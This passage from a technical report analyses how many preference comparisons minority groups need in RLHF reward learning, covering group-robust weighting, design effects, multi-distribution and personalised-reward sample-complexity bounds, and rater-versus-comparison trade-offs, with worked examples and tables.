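$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\Big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+K B_\ell^2\ln K\Big)},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and the constants $B$ bound the parameters, the gradient and the loss. The ratio $N/\min_g N_g$ is 20 if the smallest group has a 5 per cent share and 2 if two groups are equal, so the 5 per cent group needs ten times as many steps for the same guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a variant that draws every group equally often. The ratio then becomes $K$, and the group's share drops out.

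$T$ counts training steps, and the loss is measured on comparisons the developer already has, so this is not a sample-complexity result. A model can minimize that loss on 50 comparisons and still mispredict the minority's next choice.

### The experiments of 2024

Ramesh and colleagues first used 300 simulated comparisons, split between two groups either equally or 60 to 240. They compared their adaptive weighting with ordinary training and with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size. They also tried each approach with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin. Over 20 runs, adaptive weighting gave the lowest worst-group loss, though its lead over fixed weights was small when the groups differed only in size.

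The two groups in the main version of this test don't actually disagree. A prompt is a pair of numbers $x_1,x_2$ and an answer is a whole number $y$ from 0 to 7. Multiplying out the published features and weights gives both groups the same reward,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\Big[Y\cos(\pi x_j)+\tfrac{3}{Y}\sin(\pi x_j)\Big],\qquad Y=1+\tfrac{y}{8}.$$

The model receives the features in a different order for each group, so one set of weights can't fit both. The test therefore shows that the method can balance two groups that compete for the same parameters, but not that it can resolve conflicting preferences.

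An appendix repeats the test with identical features and different rewards, which is closer to a real minority's situation. GR-DPO again had the lowest worst-group reward error when the groups also differed in which pairs of answers they compared. The IPO version overfitted, and its worst-group reward error was higher than plain IPO's. When the groups differed only in size, it matched fixed weights exactly.

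The language-model test used Gemma-2B and survey questions from Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, a country's most popular option became the preferred answer, and another option, picked at random, became the rejected one. No individual made these comparisons, and they left out minority preferences within each country. Over five runs, adaptive weighting reduced the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-performing country compared with plain IPO.

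Most of the weight went to groups 2 and 5, which had the lowest accuracy before this training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data. The method raises the weight of groups with high loss, whatever their size, so this experiment provides little evidence about small groups. The test sets were also small, at 10 per cent of each country's items, or about 71 for Japan. This gives Japan's accuracy a standard error of up to 6 percentage points.

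A group can also have a high loss because its choices are inconsistent, even when the model serves it well. If a group picks its preferred answer 60 per cent of the time, even a perfect model of its choices has a loss of 0.67 per comparison, whereas the minimum for a group that does so 90 per cent of the time is 0.33. The method will keep putting weight on the less consistent group after there is nothing left to learn about its preferences. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would avoid this, but estimating that loss for a small group also takes data.

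### What a weight of 19 does

If a pooled reward without group labels is fitted to 950 majority comparisons at weight 1 and 50 minority comparisons at weight $w$, the weighting shifts the average that the reward learns, because the minority counts as if its share were $50w/(950+50w)$. At $w=19$ the two groups have equal influence.

Weighting a minority up can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, where the minority is 95 per cent consistent and the majority 60 per cent, the minority's answer wins once the group's effective share exceeds 18 per cent, which takes a weight of about 4.2. If both groups are equally consistent and want opposite answers, a weight of 19 produces a tie, and with any higher weight the minority's answer wins every disputed pair. The worst-group objective would produce the tie, scoring both answers equally.

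Weighting also makes the average noisier. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which a sampling design raises the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, give the formula that Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for unequal weights: one plus the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which simplifies to

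$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(950+50\times19)^2}{950+50\times19^2}=\frac{3{,}610{,}000}{19{,}000}=190.$$

The 1,000 weighted comparisons estimate the average about as precisely as 190 equally weighted ones would.

| Weight on each minority comparison | Minority's effective share | Effective sample size | Minority's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
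| 5 | 21% | 655 | 50 |
| 10 | 34% | 353 | 50 |
| 19 | 50% | 190 | 50 |
| 50 | 72% | 95 | 50 |

One can check the 190 directly. With equal influence, the result is half the minority's average plus half the majority's. If single choices have variance $v$ in both groups, its variance is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{v}{50}+\frac14\cdot\frac{v}{950}=\frac{v}{190}.$$

The 50 minority comparisons account for 95 per cent of that variance. Even an unlimited number of majority comparisons would raise the effective size only to 200, four times the minority's count. Weighting is still better than discarding 900 majority comparisons to balance the groups, which would leave an effective size of 100.

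Kish's formula is a rough guide. Zipf and Valliant point out that it rests on very restrictive assumptions and can mislead when a survey deliberately samples subgroups at different rates. In their example of spending by mental health organisations, the formula gives a design effect of 6.3, while a method that uses each organisation's size gives 0.7. For preferences, the formula assumes that both groups are equally inconsistent. If every member of each group always made the same choice, as in the report's opening case, weighting would add no noise.

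The effective size of 190 applies to the balanced average of both groups. An estimate of the minority's own preferences is still based on 50 comparisons, because multiplying all 50 losses by 19 doesn't change which reward minimises their sum.

### Overfitting to the fifty

A reward model with 768 features can nearly always reproduce 50 choices exactly, including any mistaken ones. If members pick against their own preference 10 per cent of the time, about five of the 50 choices are mistakes. Without upweighting, those five make up 0.5 per cent of the total training weight. At a weight of 19, they make up 5 per cent, as much as 95 majority comparisons. If the developer also penalises large feature weights but leaves the penalty unchanged, it restrains the model less because the upweighted losses are larger.

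Sampling the minority's comparisons more often has a similar effect. In 10,000 steps that alternate between the groups, each minority comparison comes up about 100 times and each majority comparison about five times.

Adaptive weighting can then give the minority too little weight. Once the model has memorised the minority's 50 comparisons, their training loss is close to zero and the majority's is higher, so the method shifts weight to the majority even if the model predicts new minority choices badly. Testing on held-out comparisons would reveal this, but a group with only 50 can't spare enough for a reliable test.

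*STaR-DRO* (2026), which develops adaptive weighting for other language tasks, also argues that spreading adaptive weights over all groups is more likely to amplify noise in preference data, because these datasets typically have few observations per group. It proposes giving extra weight to only a few persistently difficult groups and capping the increase, but leaves applying this to preference data for future work.

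### Later methods

Research since 2024 has changed what the weights apply to and how fast they respond. *FairPO* (2025) applies the worst-group objective to multi-label classification, where the groups are sets of labels rather than people. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) drops sample weights and, during reinforcement learning, scores each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group, so that a common group's scoring doesn't set the standard for everyone. *TPO* (2026) keeps the group weights and guards against errors in the preference labels and changes in the prompts. In its version of DPO, the optimal gap between the chosen and rejected answers is finite, which should make memorising a few choices less harmful.

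*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the worst-performing data source changed 31 times per 1,000 steps on average in its DPO experiments. Ramesh and colleagues' weights accumulate all past losses, so they may react late to such changes. Zang and colleagues instead choose the next source by its recent average loss, plus a bonus that grows the longer the source has gone unsampled. With $K$ sources and $T$ steps, the total excess of the worst source's loss over the best achievable value grows roughly as $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, so halving the average excess per step takes about 16 times as many steps.

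The proof assumes convex losses and fresh, independent samples at every step. A group with 50 stored comparisons runs out of fresh samples after five batches of ten, and any further sampling repeats comparisons already used.

### Choosing which group to ask next

Sampling works differently when the developer can go back to people and ask for new comparisons. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao studied the general problem in *On-Demand Sampling* (2022), under the name multi-distribution learning. A learner faces $k$ distributions of labelled examples, one per group, and may request the next example from whichever group it likes. It has to return one predictor $\hat h$ that satisfies

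$$\max_i \mathrm{err}_i(\hat h)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max_i \mathrm{err}_i(h)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{err}_i$ is the error rate on group $i$ and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of allowed predictors. The size of $\mathcal{H}$ enters through its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. For linear rules on 768 features, $d$ is 768.

Learning each group separately takes about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With on-demand sampling, the total falls to about

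$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The algorithms raise the weight of groups with high error, much as Ramesh and colleagues do, but they draw new examples according to those weights. Every example helps to fit the same predictor, so the learner pays the large cost $d/\varepsilon^2$ only once. Each group then adds about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, roughly what it takes to measure an error rate to within $\varepsilon$.

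Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, put the lower bound on the number of examples at the order of $(d+k\ln k)/\varepsilon^2$, while the best known upper bound had an extra term of up to $dk/\varepsilon$. Later that year, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gave upper bounds that match the lower bound up to slowly growing factors. If some predictor makes no errors on any group, about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough.

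With $d=768$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all constants set to 1, two groups need 77,000 examples in total instead of 153,600, and twenty groups need 78,800 instead of about 1.5 million. The saving is at most half for two groups but can be much larger for many. The bound limits only the total number of examples, so most of them may still have to come from the minority, and it does not include the price of recruiting minority annotators.

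The theorem's most important assumption is that one predictor has to serve every group. If two groups make opposite choices on every pair, the lowest possible worst-group error is 50 per cent, and the theorem only guarantees a result within $\varepsilon$ of that, which doesn't help either group. Adding the group's name to the input removes the conflict but can also remove the reduction in the number of examples needed. Separate weights for each of 20 groups make $d$ 20 times as large, and the formula then gives about as many examples as learning the groups one by one. The reduction depends on the groups sharing most of their preferences.

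The learner must also be able to change which group it samples as results come in. Recruiting annotators takes time, so a developer may manage only a few rounds of sampling. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies how many more samples a learner needs when the number of rounds is limited.

### From labelled examples to comparisons

A comparison is a labelled example, with the pair of answers as input and the choice as label, so the bound applies directly to the error rate in predicting choices. It doesn't cover the accuracy of the reward scores or the quality of a tuned model's answers. As of October 2026, no published result appears to give the $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ rate for a tuned language model whose developer chooses which group to ask next.

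The closest result uses a related theory, multi-group learning, in which one predictor has to compete with the best predictor for each group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider one prompt with $m$ possible answers and $K$ known groups that may overlap. Each of $T$ users makes one comparison. Because the policy can give different groups different answers, the groups don't have to share a ranking. With high probability, no fixed way of answering beats the learned policy in any group by an average margin much larger than

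$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)(1+\tau+\log K)}{T p_k}},$$

up to constants and slowly growing terms, where $\tau$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p_k$ the group's share of users. The margin is the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it. $Tp_k$ is the group's expected count, so a 5 per cent group among 100,000 users has the same guarantee as a 50 per cent group among 10,000, apart from the slowly growing terms.

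The full formula includes its constants, so it can be tested on a small case. With two answers, two groups, no KL limit and 95 per cent confidence, a 5 per cent group needs about 600 comparisons before the guaranteed margin drops below 1, the largest margin possible. Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 2,200, all for a single prompt. The method itself probably needs far fewer comparisons than the guarantee requires.

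In a test with human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the average rating under the best fixed choice was 1.08 times that under the learned policy, compared with 1.28 times for a method that ignored groups. The algorithm could choose which two answers to show each user, but users were drawn at random from the population, so it could not choose which group to ask.

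Methods that do choose the annotator generally have a different aim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes designs that pick the annotator and the comparison together to learn as much as possible about one shared reward. Each annotator has a reliability parameter for how closely their choices follow that reward. If the parameter can't be negative, the best fit for someone with opposite preferences is zero, the same as for someone who clicks at random. The expected information from that person's answers would then be zero, and the design would stop selecting them, so a minority could supply even fewer comparisons than under random sampling.

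## How many comparisons each person must give: the bounds of Park and colleagues

A developer can keep every annotator's preferences without sorting people into groups by fitting a separate reward to each person, but each person then has to make at least as many comparisons as there are features. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, worked out how far other people's comparisons can reduce the number each person must make.

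### Shared features, personal weights

Suppose $N$ people make $N_p$ comparisons each, so $N$ now counts people instead of comparisons. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into a list $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ numbers. A function $\psi$, the same for everybody, condenses these into $k$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. Person $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y)=\theta_i\cdot\psi(\phi(x,y)),$$

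where $\theta_i$ holds that person's $k$ weights. If one feature measures length, someone who likes short answers has a negative weight on it.

Training fits $\psi$ and everyone's weights together to make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. SharedRep-RLHF has a similar structure for groups, but its mixing weights can't be negative. Park and colleagues then compute a separate pessimistic policy for each person, which maximises the lowest expected reward across all the reward functions that fit the data about equally well.

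### What the upper bound charges for

Let a person's loss be the expected reward they miss by getting the learned policy instead of their ideal one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for everybody at once,

$$\text{loss}_i\;\le\;C\,\Lambda_i\sqrt{\frac{k\,S}{N N_p}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{N_p}},$$

leaving out a small regularisation term. $S$ measures how many different sets of rewards the model can represent, and $\Lambda_i$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the answers that suit person $i$.

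The first term is the error from learning the features. Everyone's comparisons reduce it, so its denominator is the total number of comparisons, $NN_p$. The second term is the error from learning one person's weights, which only that person's $N_p$ comparisons can reduce. It includes $\log(N/\delta)$ because the guarantee has to hold for all $N$ people together. At 95 per cent confidence, this logarithm is 9.9 for 1,000 people and 16.8 for a million.

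If the features are weighted sums of the $d$ raw numbers, $S$ is roughly $dk+Nk$, apart from a logarithmic factor. That is one unit for each number to fit: $dk$ for the features and $k$ for each person. The first term then becomes

$$\frac{dk^2}{NN_p}+\frac{k^2}{N_p},$$

so part of it doesn't shrink as more people join. With $d=768$ and $k=10$, and leaving out logarithms, the numerators over $N_p$ are:

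| People | Learning the features, $dk^2/N$ | Remainder, $k^2+k$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,680 | 110 | 7,790 |
| 100 | 768 | 110 | 878 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 110 | 187 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 110 | 118 |

Fitting each person separately would require 768 on the same scale, so sharing appears to need fewer comparisons per person above about 117 people. But these figures set every constant to 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constants in the theorem multiply the first term by about 91 relative to the second, and at $k=10$ the guarantee for sharing would then never be better than the one for separate fitting. The table is useful for seeing how the number of comparisons changes with the number of people, but not for finding the point at which sharing starts to need fewer.

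### What nobody else's data can reduce

Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If $k$ is above 6 and $N_p$ is at least some multiple of $k$, then for any given person there are problems on which every method has a loss of at least

$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{k}{N_p}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the worst coverage allowed. The number of people doesn't appear. To see why, suppose the developer already knew the features exactly. Other people's comparisons would then carry no information about $\theta_i$, and the task would be the one that Zhu and colleagues analysed, with $k$ features instead of $d$.

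Halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound, but here they must all come from the same person, so recruiting more annotators does not help.

For linear features, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about $\sqrt k$, because of the $k^2/N_p$ above. At $k=10$, that is a factor of 3.2 in the loss, or 10 in the number of comparisons. Park and colleagues do not close this gap. They call their method near-optimal for more general features because $S$ can be small, but $S$ has to cover everyone's weights as well as the features, so it would normally include $Nk$ in that case too.

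If group members have identical preferences, fifty comparisons estimate a group reward about equally well whether one member or fifty supplied them. For personal rewards with ten features, the bound's $\sqrt{k/N_p}$ term is 0.45 when one person gives 50 comparisons, but 3.2 when fifty people give one each, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

Poor coverage can raise the number of comparisons needed from people with unusual tastes. Park and colleagues note that $\Lambda_i$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio between how often the person's ideal policy gives an answer and how often that answer appears among the candidates. Suppose the language model writes someone's ideal kind of answer one time in 100. Then $\Lambda_i$ could be as high as 10, and that person would need up to 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee as someone whose ideal answer always appears.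 The developer could avoid this by generating candidates that suit more tastes.

### Someone who joins later

When a person arrives after training, the developer freezes the features $\psi$ learned from other people and fits only the newcomer's $k$ weights. Park and colleagues prove the same bound for this case, with $\log(1/\delta)$ in place of $\log(N/\delta)$, because it has to hold for only one person. At 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm is 3.0, compared with 9.9 for 1,000 people.

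The newcomer still needs $N_p$ comparisons of their own, and their reward must be a weighted sum of the learned features. If they care whether answers cite sources and nobody in the original data did, the features may contain nothing about citations. More comparisons from the newcomer won't help while $\psi$ stays frozen.

### A minimum even for contributing

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, found that the comparisons needed divide in the same way under a different model of preference. Each item is a point in $d$ dimensions, and each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever item is closer to it. This can describe someone who likes answers of about 200 words and dislikes shorter or longer ones. Everyone measures closeness with the same metric, which determines how much each feature matters and how features combine.

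The metric has $D=d(d+1)/2$ unknown numbers and each ideal point has $d$. With $K$ people, at least $D+dK$ measurements are therefore necessary, an average of

$$d+\frac{D}{K}$$

each. Canal and colleagues construct a set of comparisons that achieves this minimum. With ten features, one person alone needs 65 measurements, 11 people need 15 each and 55 people need 11 each. No number of people brings it below ten.

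These figures assume that people report exactly how much closer one item is than the other. When people simply choose between the two items, with some noise, Canal and colleagues prove that an average of about $d+d^2/K$ comparisons per person is enough, up to constants and logarithms. If the metric depends on only $r$ combinations of the features, the requirement falls to about $r+dr/K$, so $r$ corresponds to $k$ in the model of Park and colleagues. The proof of that result requires at least on the order of $d^2$ people, though Canal and colleagues believe that on the order of $d$ would be enough.

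They tested the shared metric on 48 people who had each made 1,332 judgements, covering every pair of 37 colours in both orders. The shared metric predicted held-out choices slightly better than separate metrics when fitted to fewer than 20 pairs per person, but worse when fitted to more. This suggests that people didn't all weigh the colours' features in the same way. With only three features, each person's model had nine numbers to fit, so sharing a metric could not greatly reduce the data needed.

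*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that, in general, people who each make fewer than $d$ comparisons can't help to learn the metric, even if there are infinitely many of them. Whatever the metric, one can usually choose an ideal point that reproduces the few choices a person made, so those choices rule out no metric. But if the items have low-dimensional structure, each person can help to learn the metric within a small subspace, and the developer can combine the results.

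Much the same reasoning applies to Park and colleagues' features. If someone makes fewer than $k$ comparisons, some set of weights will usually reproduce their choices under almost any $k$ features. The developer therefore learns little about the features, even from many such people, without assuming something about how weights vary from person to person.

### The clustering trade-off

When people make too few comparisons for personal rewards, a developer can fall back on clusters. The version of Park and colleagues keeps the learned features and fits $K$ sets of weights, sorting people by best fit as EM does. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the average loss per person is at most about

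$$C\left(\frac{kK}{N_p}+\frac{kS}{NN_p}+\overline{\text{disc}}^{\,2}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The discrepancy, $\overline{\text{disc}}$, measures how much people differ from their own clusters. For each person, it is the largest gap, over all possible rewards, between how well a reward predicts that person's choices and how well it predicts the cluster's. The formula averages these gaps over everyone. More clusters make the discrepancy smaller but the first term larger. Going from 2 clusters to 20 multiplies the first term by ten, so each person would have to make ten times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

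Because of the fourth root, halving the bound would take 16 times as many comparisons even if everyone matched their cluster perfectly, compared with four times as many for personal rewards. This slower rate doesn't mean that clustering works worse in practice. A cluster of 500 people has 500 times as many comparisons as one person, but the first term includes only one person's comparisons, $N_p$. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters.

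A small group also contributes little to the average discrepancy, so the bound can be low even if that group's cluster doesn't suit it. The practical version of the algorithm may start without a model fitted to anyone in the group, because it fits each starting model to the data of one randomly chosen person. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of people, the chance that at least one starting model comes from it is about 2 per cent with two clusters and about 18 per cent with 20.

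Park and colleagues tested both approaches on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 comparisons from each of the five annotators who had made the most. With reward models based on LLaMA3 8B, personal rewards and two clusters both predicted held-out choices better than one pooled reward, by statistically significant margins over three runs. Personal rewards did worse when they froze the whole language model and trained only a final layer. This is a favourable case, and few small groups could supply that much data.

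In January 2026, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha repeated the clustering test with more people in a student project, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. They split 21 annotators from the same Reddit dataset into two groups and trained reward models based on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older and smaller language model. The pooled reward model correctly predicted 52.1 per cent of held-out choices, and the two group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent.

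The gain is at most 1.1 percentage points, reported without error bars. Every model performed close to chance, so the results are a poor test of whether clustering helps.

The evidence for the two groups is weak too. Shashidhar and colleagues, who call their work preliminary, described each annotator by 16 learned numbers and compared annotators by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest similarity they list is 0.45, but 21 random lists of 16 numbers would contain, on average, about seven pairs at least that similar.

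### The diversity assumption

The bounds for personal rewards need one more assumption, and small groups strain it. The people in the data must care about different things, so that every direction in the space of features matters to enough of them. Park and colleagues require that

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i\theta_i^{\top}\Big)\;\ge\;c\,\frac Nk,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. It equals the total squared weight that people put on whichever direction they care about least. If everyone's weight vector has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to $N$, so $N/k$ is what an even spread would give. The assumption allows an uneven spread, but only up to a constant factor.

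An appendix to the paper contains the bounds that remain without this assumption (and two technical ones that accompany it). The average loss over all $N$ people is then at most

$$C\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{S}{NN_p}},$$

which is about as good as before. For any one person, however, the bound is only $C\Lambda\sqrt{S/N_p}$, which is $\sqrt N$ times larger, because the proof can't exclude the possibility that nearly all of the error falls on that person. With linear features, $S$ contains $Nk$, so the individual bound even grows as more people join. Diversity is what turns a guarantee for the average person into a useful one for each person.

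Suppose there are two features, and everybody cares about exactly one of them. A fraction $1-\alpha$ of people have weights $(1,0)$ and the rest have $(0,1)$. The sum of the $\theta_i\theta_i^{\top}$ is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}(1-\alpha)N&0\\0&\alpha N\end{pmatrix},$$

and for a minority its smallest eigenvalue is $\alpha N$, where an even spread would give $N/2$. For 1,000 people who make 50 comparisons each:

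| People who care about the second feature | Smallest eigenvalue | Fraction of $N/2$ | Comparisons that reveal the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 25,000 |
| 20% | 200 | 2/5 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 1/10 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 | 1/50 | 500 |

Park and colleagues don't discuss rare tastes, so the following is an inference from their assumption. A 1 per cent group still satisfies the assumption if $c$ is small enough, but a smaller $c$ weakens the guarantee. The proof converts errors in predicted rewards into errors in the features by dividing by the smallest eigenvalue, so the factor $k$ in the first term stands for $N/\lambda_{\min}$. In the example, this factor is 2 with an even split and 100 with a 1 per cent minority.

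The first term is therefore 50 times larger than the theorem suggests. The last column of the table shows why. Only people who care about the second feature make choices that depend on it, so how well the model can learn it depends on the number of comparisons from that group. The 49,500 comparisons from everyone else help the model learn only the first feature.

The smallest eigenvalue falls further when the minority partly agrees with the majority. If members of the 1 per cent group have weights $(0.8,0.6)$, so that they mostly want what the majority wants, it falls to about 3.6, or 1/140 of $N/2$. Their distinctive preference has less influence on their choices, so each choice contains less evidence of it.

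Shared features help least when a minority cares about something that hardly anyone else notices, and help more when it wants the exact opposite of what the majority wants. If most people have weight 1 on a feature and a few have weight −1, the squares of the weights are equal, and the majority's comparisons help to learn the feature for both sides. The 50 people who want short answers, in a dataset where everyone else wants warm ones, might be such a case if one feature runs from short to warm. Each of them would still have to make enough comparisons to determine their own weights.

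### Is diversity necessary?

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (May 2026), Kang argues that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning. The model again has shared features and personal weights. In each round, a random user arrives with a prompt, the system offers a few answers, the user picks one, and the system refits its rewards. Regret is the user's reward for their best answer minus their reward for the answer the system ranks first.

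Kang's condition requires less than full diversity. Users' weights only need to span the directions in which an error in the features could change which answer is best for somebody, because other errors don't matter. A simple sufficient condition is that the average of $\theta_i\theta_i^{\top}$ has no zero eigenvalue.

Kang proves that when the condition holds, a learner that simply follows its current best estimate has a total regret below a fixed limit, however many rounds it runs. When the condition fails, worst-case total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class, whose members must keep giving answers not too far from the original model's.

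In Kang's result for a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for an expected regret of $\varepsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Halving the regret takes a fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas halving the loss in the bound of Park and colleagues quadruples the number needed. The two results are compatible because Kang assumes that every user's best answer beats the second best by a minimum margin on every prompt, so the regret is zero once the estimated rewards are accurate enough to put the best answer first. The lower bound of Park and colleagues also covers problems where the margin is tiny.

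A minority of any size satisfies the sufficient condition, because in the two-feature example both eigenvalues are above zero whenever $\alpha$ is. The group's size does affect the constants. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest rise in average prediction loss that a mistake with any regret can cause. A mistake that affects only 1 per cent of users raises the average by a hundredth of what it adds to their own loss. If such a mistake sets $\gamma$, the guarantee requires about 2,500 times as many comparisons for a 1 per cent group as for half the users. This too is an inference from the formula, and the number actually needed may well be lower.

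Kang's simulations don't include a rare taste. The main one had 10 equally common users, 10 shared features and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 rounds per user. Kang ran it three times on one problem that had passed a check for diversity, varying the amount of randomness in the answers offered. Total regret rose quickly at first, then by less than 1 per cent in the second half. This fits the claim that diversity is sufficient, but no simulation tested what happens when diversity is lacking.

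A second set of simulations used fixed datasets of up to 100,000 comparisons from 10, 50 or 100 users. The smallest eigenvalue of the average $\theta_i\theta_i^{\top}$ was 0.12 with 10 users, 13 with 50 and 23 with 100, so the 10-user population was far less diverse than the others. Regret fell roughly exponentially in all three. The large amount of data per person may have made up for the lower diversity, since each of the 10 users supplied about 10,000 comparisons in the largest dataset, compared with about 1,000 for each of the 100.

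## More raters or more comparisons per rater: DeepMind's reward-feature study

A developer who can pay for 1,000 comparisons could ask ten people for 100 each, or 1,000 people for one each. Barreto and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) derived a bound that bears on this choice. They treat annotators, whom they call raters, as a random sample from a larger population of users. They also built a reward model that adapts to a new user after a few dozen comparisons.

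### Variation within raters and between them

Suppose the developer draws $m$ raters at random and asks each for $n$ comparisons. Take any fixed model of people's choices, and measure its loss on a scale from 0 to 1 (a capped and rescaled version of the usual training loss). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on the $mn$ comparisons differs from the average over the whole population by at most

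$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater, and it is large when the model predicts some people well and others badly, as a pooled reward does with a majority and a minority.

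The proof first averages each rater's $n$ losses into a single number. Comparisons by the same rater are related, but the $m$ averages are independent because each rater is drawn separately at random. Each average has variance $V_{\text{within}}/n+V_{\text{between}}$. Bernstein's inequality then bounds how far the mean of the $m$ averages is likely to be from its expected value.

More comparisons per rater reduce only the first variance term. With a fixed set of raters, the bound therefore levels off above zero however large $n$ becomes, because more answers from the same people provide no information about people the developer never asked. With more raters, the bound falls towards zero roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, even if each rater makes only one comparison.

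For a fixed total $mn$, the bound is lowest at $n=1$. Suppose $\delta=0.05$, $V_{\text{within}}=0.04$ and $V_{\text{between}}=0.01$. Then $g$ is 3.69, and 1,000 comparisons give:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would lower 0.047 only to 0.042, and about 270 people giving one comparison each would achieve the same. In survey terms, asking 100 people for ten comparisons each has a design effect of 2.8, so the 1,000 comparisons estimate the average about as precisely as 357 comparisons from different people would.

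All this assumes that a comparison costs the same whoever makes it. If recruiting a rater costs as much as $F$ comparisons, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about

$$n=\sqrt{F\,\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}.$$

With the variances above and $F=25$, that is ten comparisons per rater. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting many raters for a few comparisons each isn't always feasible.

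*One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses two datasets that differ greatly in this respect. PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with language models, has 1,287 users with about six conversations each after filtering. The Reddit summaries dataset has 40 users with about 3,750 comparisons each. If both were random samples with the variances above, and each PRISM conversation supplied one comparison, the bound would be 0.011 for PRISM and 0.084 for Reddit, even though Reddit has nearly 20 times as many comparisons.

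Variation between raters also matters for testing models. In simulations from *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how each rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 for one dataset and one error measure.

### What a bound on the average leaves out

The bound covers the average loss over the population, so it guarantees little for a small group. A model could get every choice by a group making up 2 per cent of the population wrong (a loss of 1) and every other choice right (a loss of 0), and its average loss would be only 0.02.

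The variances in the example rule out a case that extreme unless the model also does fairly badly on everyone else. But a between-rater variance of 0.01 allows a 2 per cent group to have a loss 0.7 higher than everyone else's. That group would add 0.014 to the average, which is still within the bound.

Even an exact measure of the average loss wouldn't show whether the failures fall on the same people. A model with an average loss of 0.02 might fail on every comparison from 2 per cent of people, or on a random 2 per cent of everyone's comparisons. If 1,000 raters make one comparison each, both kinds of model fail about 20 times, and the developer can't tell them apart. If each rater makes two, the first kind fails twice on about 20 people, and the second on hardly anyone. Collecting one comparison per rater is the most efficient way to estimate the average, but it can't reveal this difference.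 Saravanan and colleagues found the same limitation in anonymous choices.

Averages also understate what personalisation is worth to a minority. Barreto and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks one of two answers and scores a point if a randomly drawn user likes it. Let $z(h)$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers the first answer. A player who must choose before seeing the user can expect at most

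$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big),$$

while one who sees the user first can expect $\mathbb{E}[\max(z,1-z)]$, which is at least as high. If 5 per cent of users always want short answers and the rest always want warm ones, knowing the user raises the expected score from 0.95 to 1. The short-answer group's score rises from 0 to 1.

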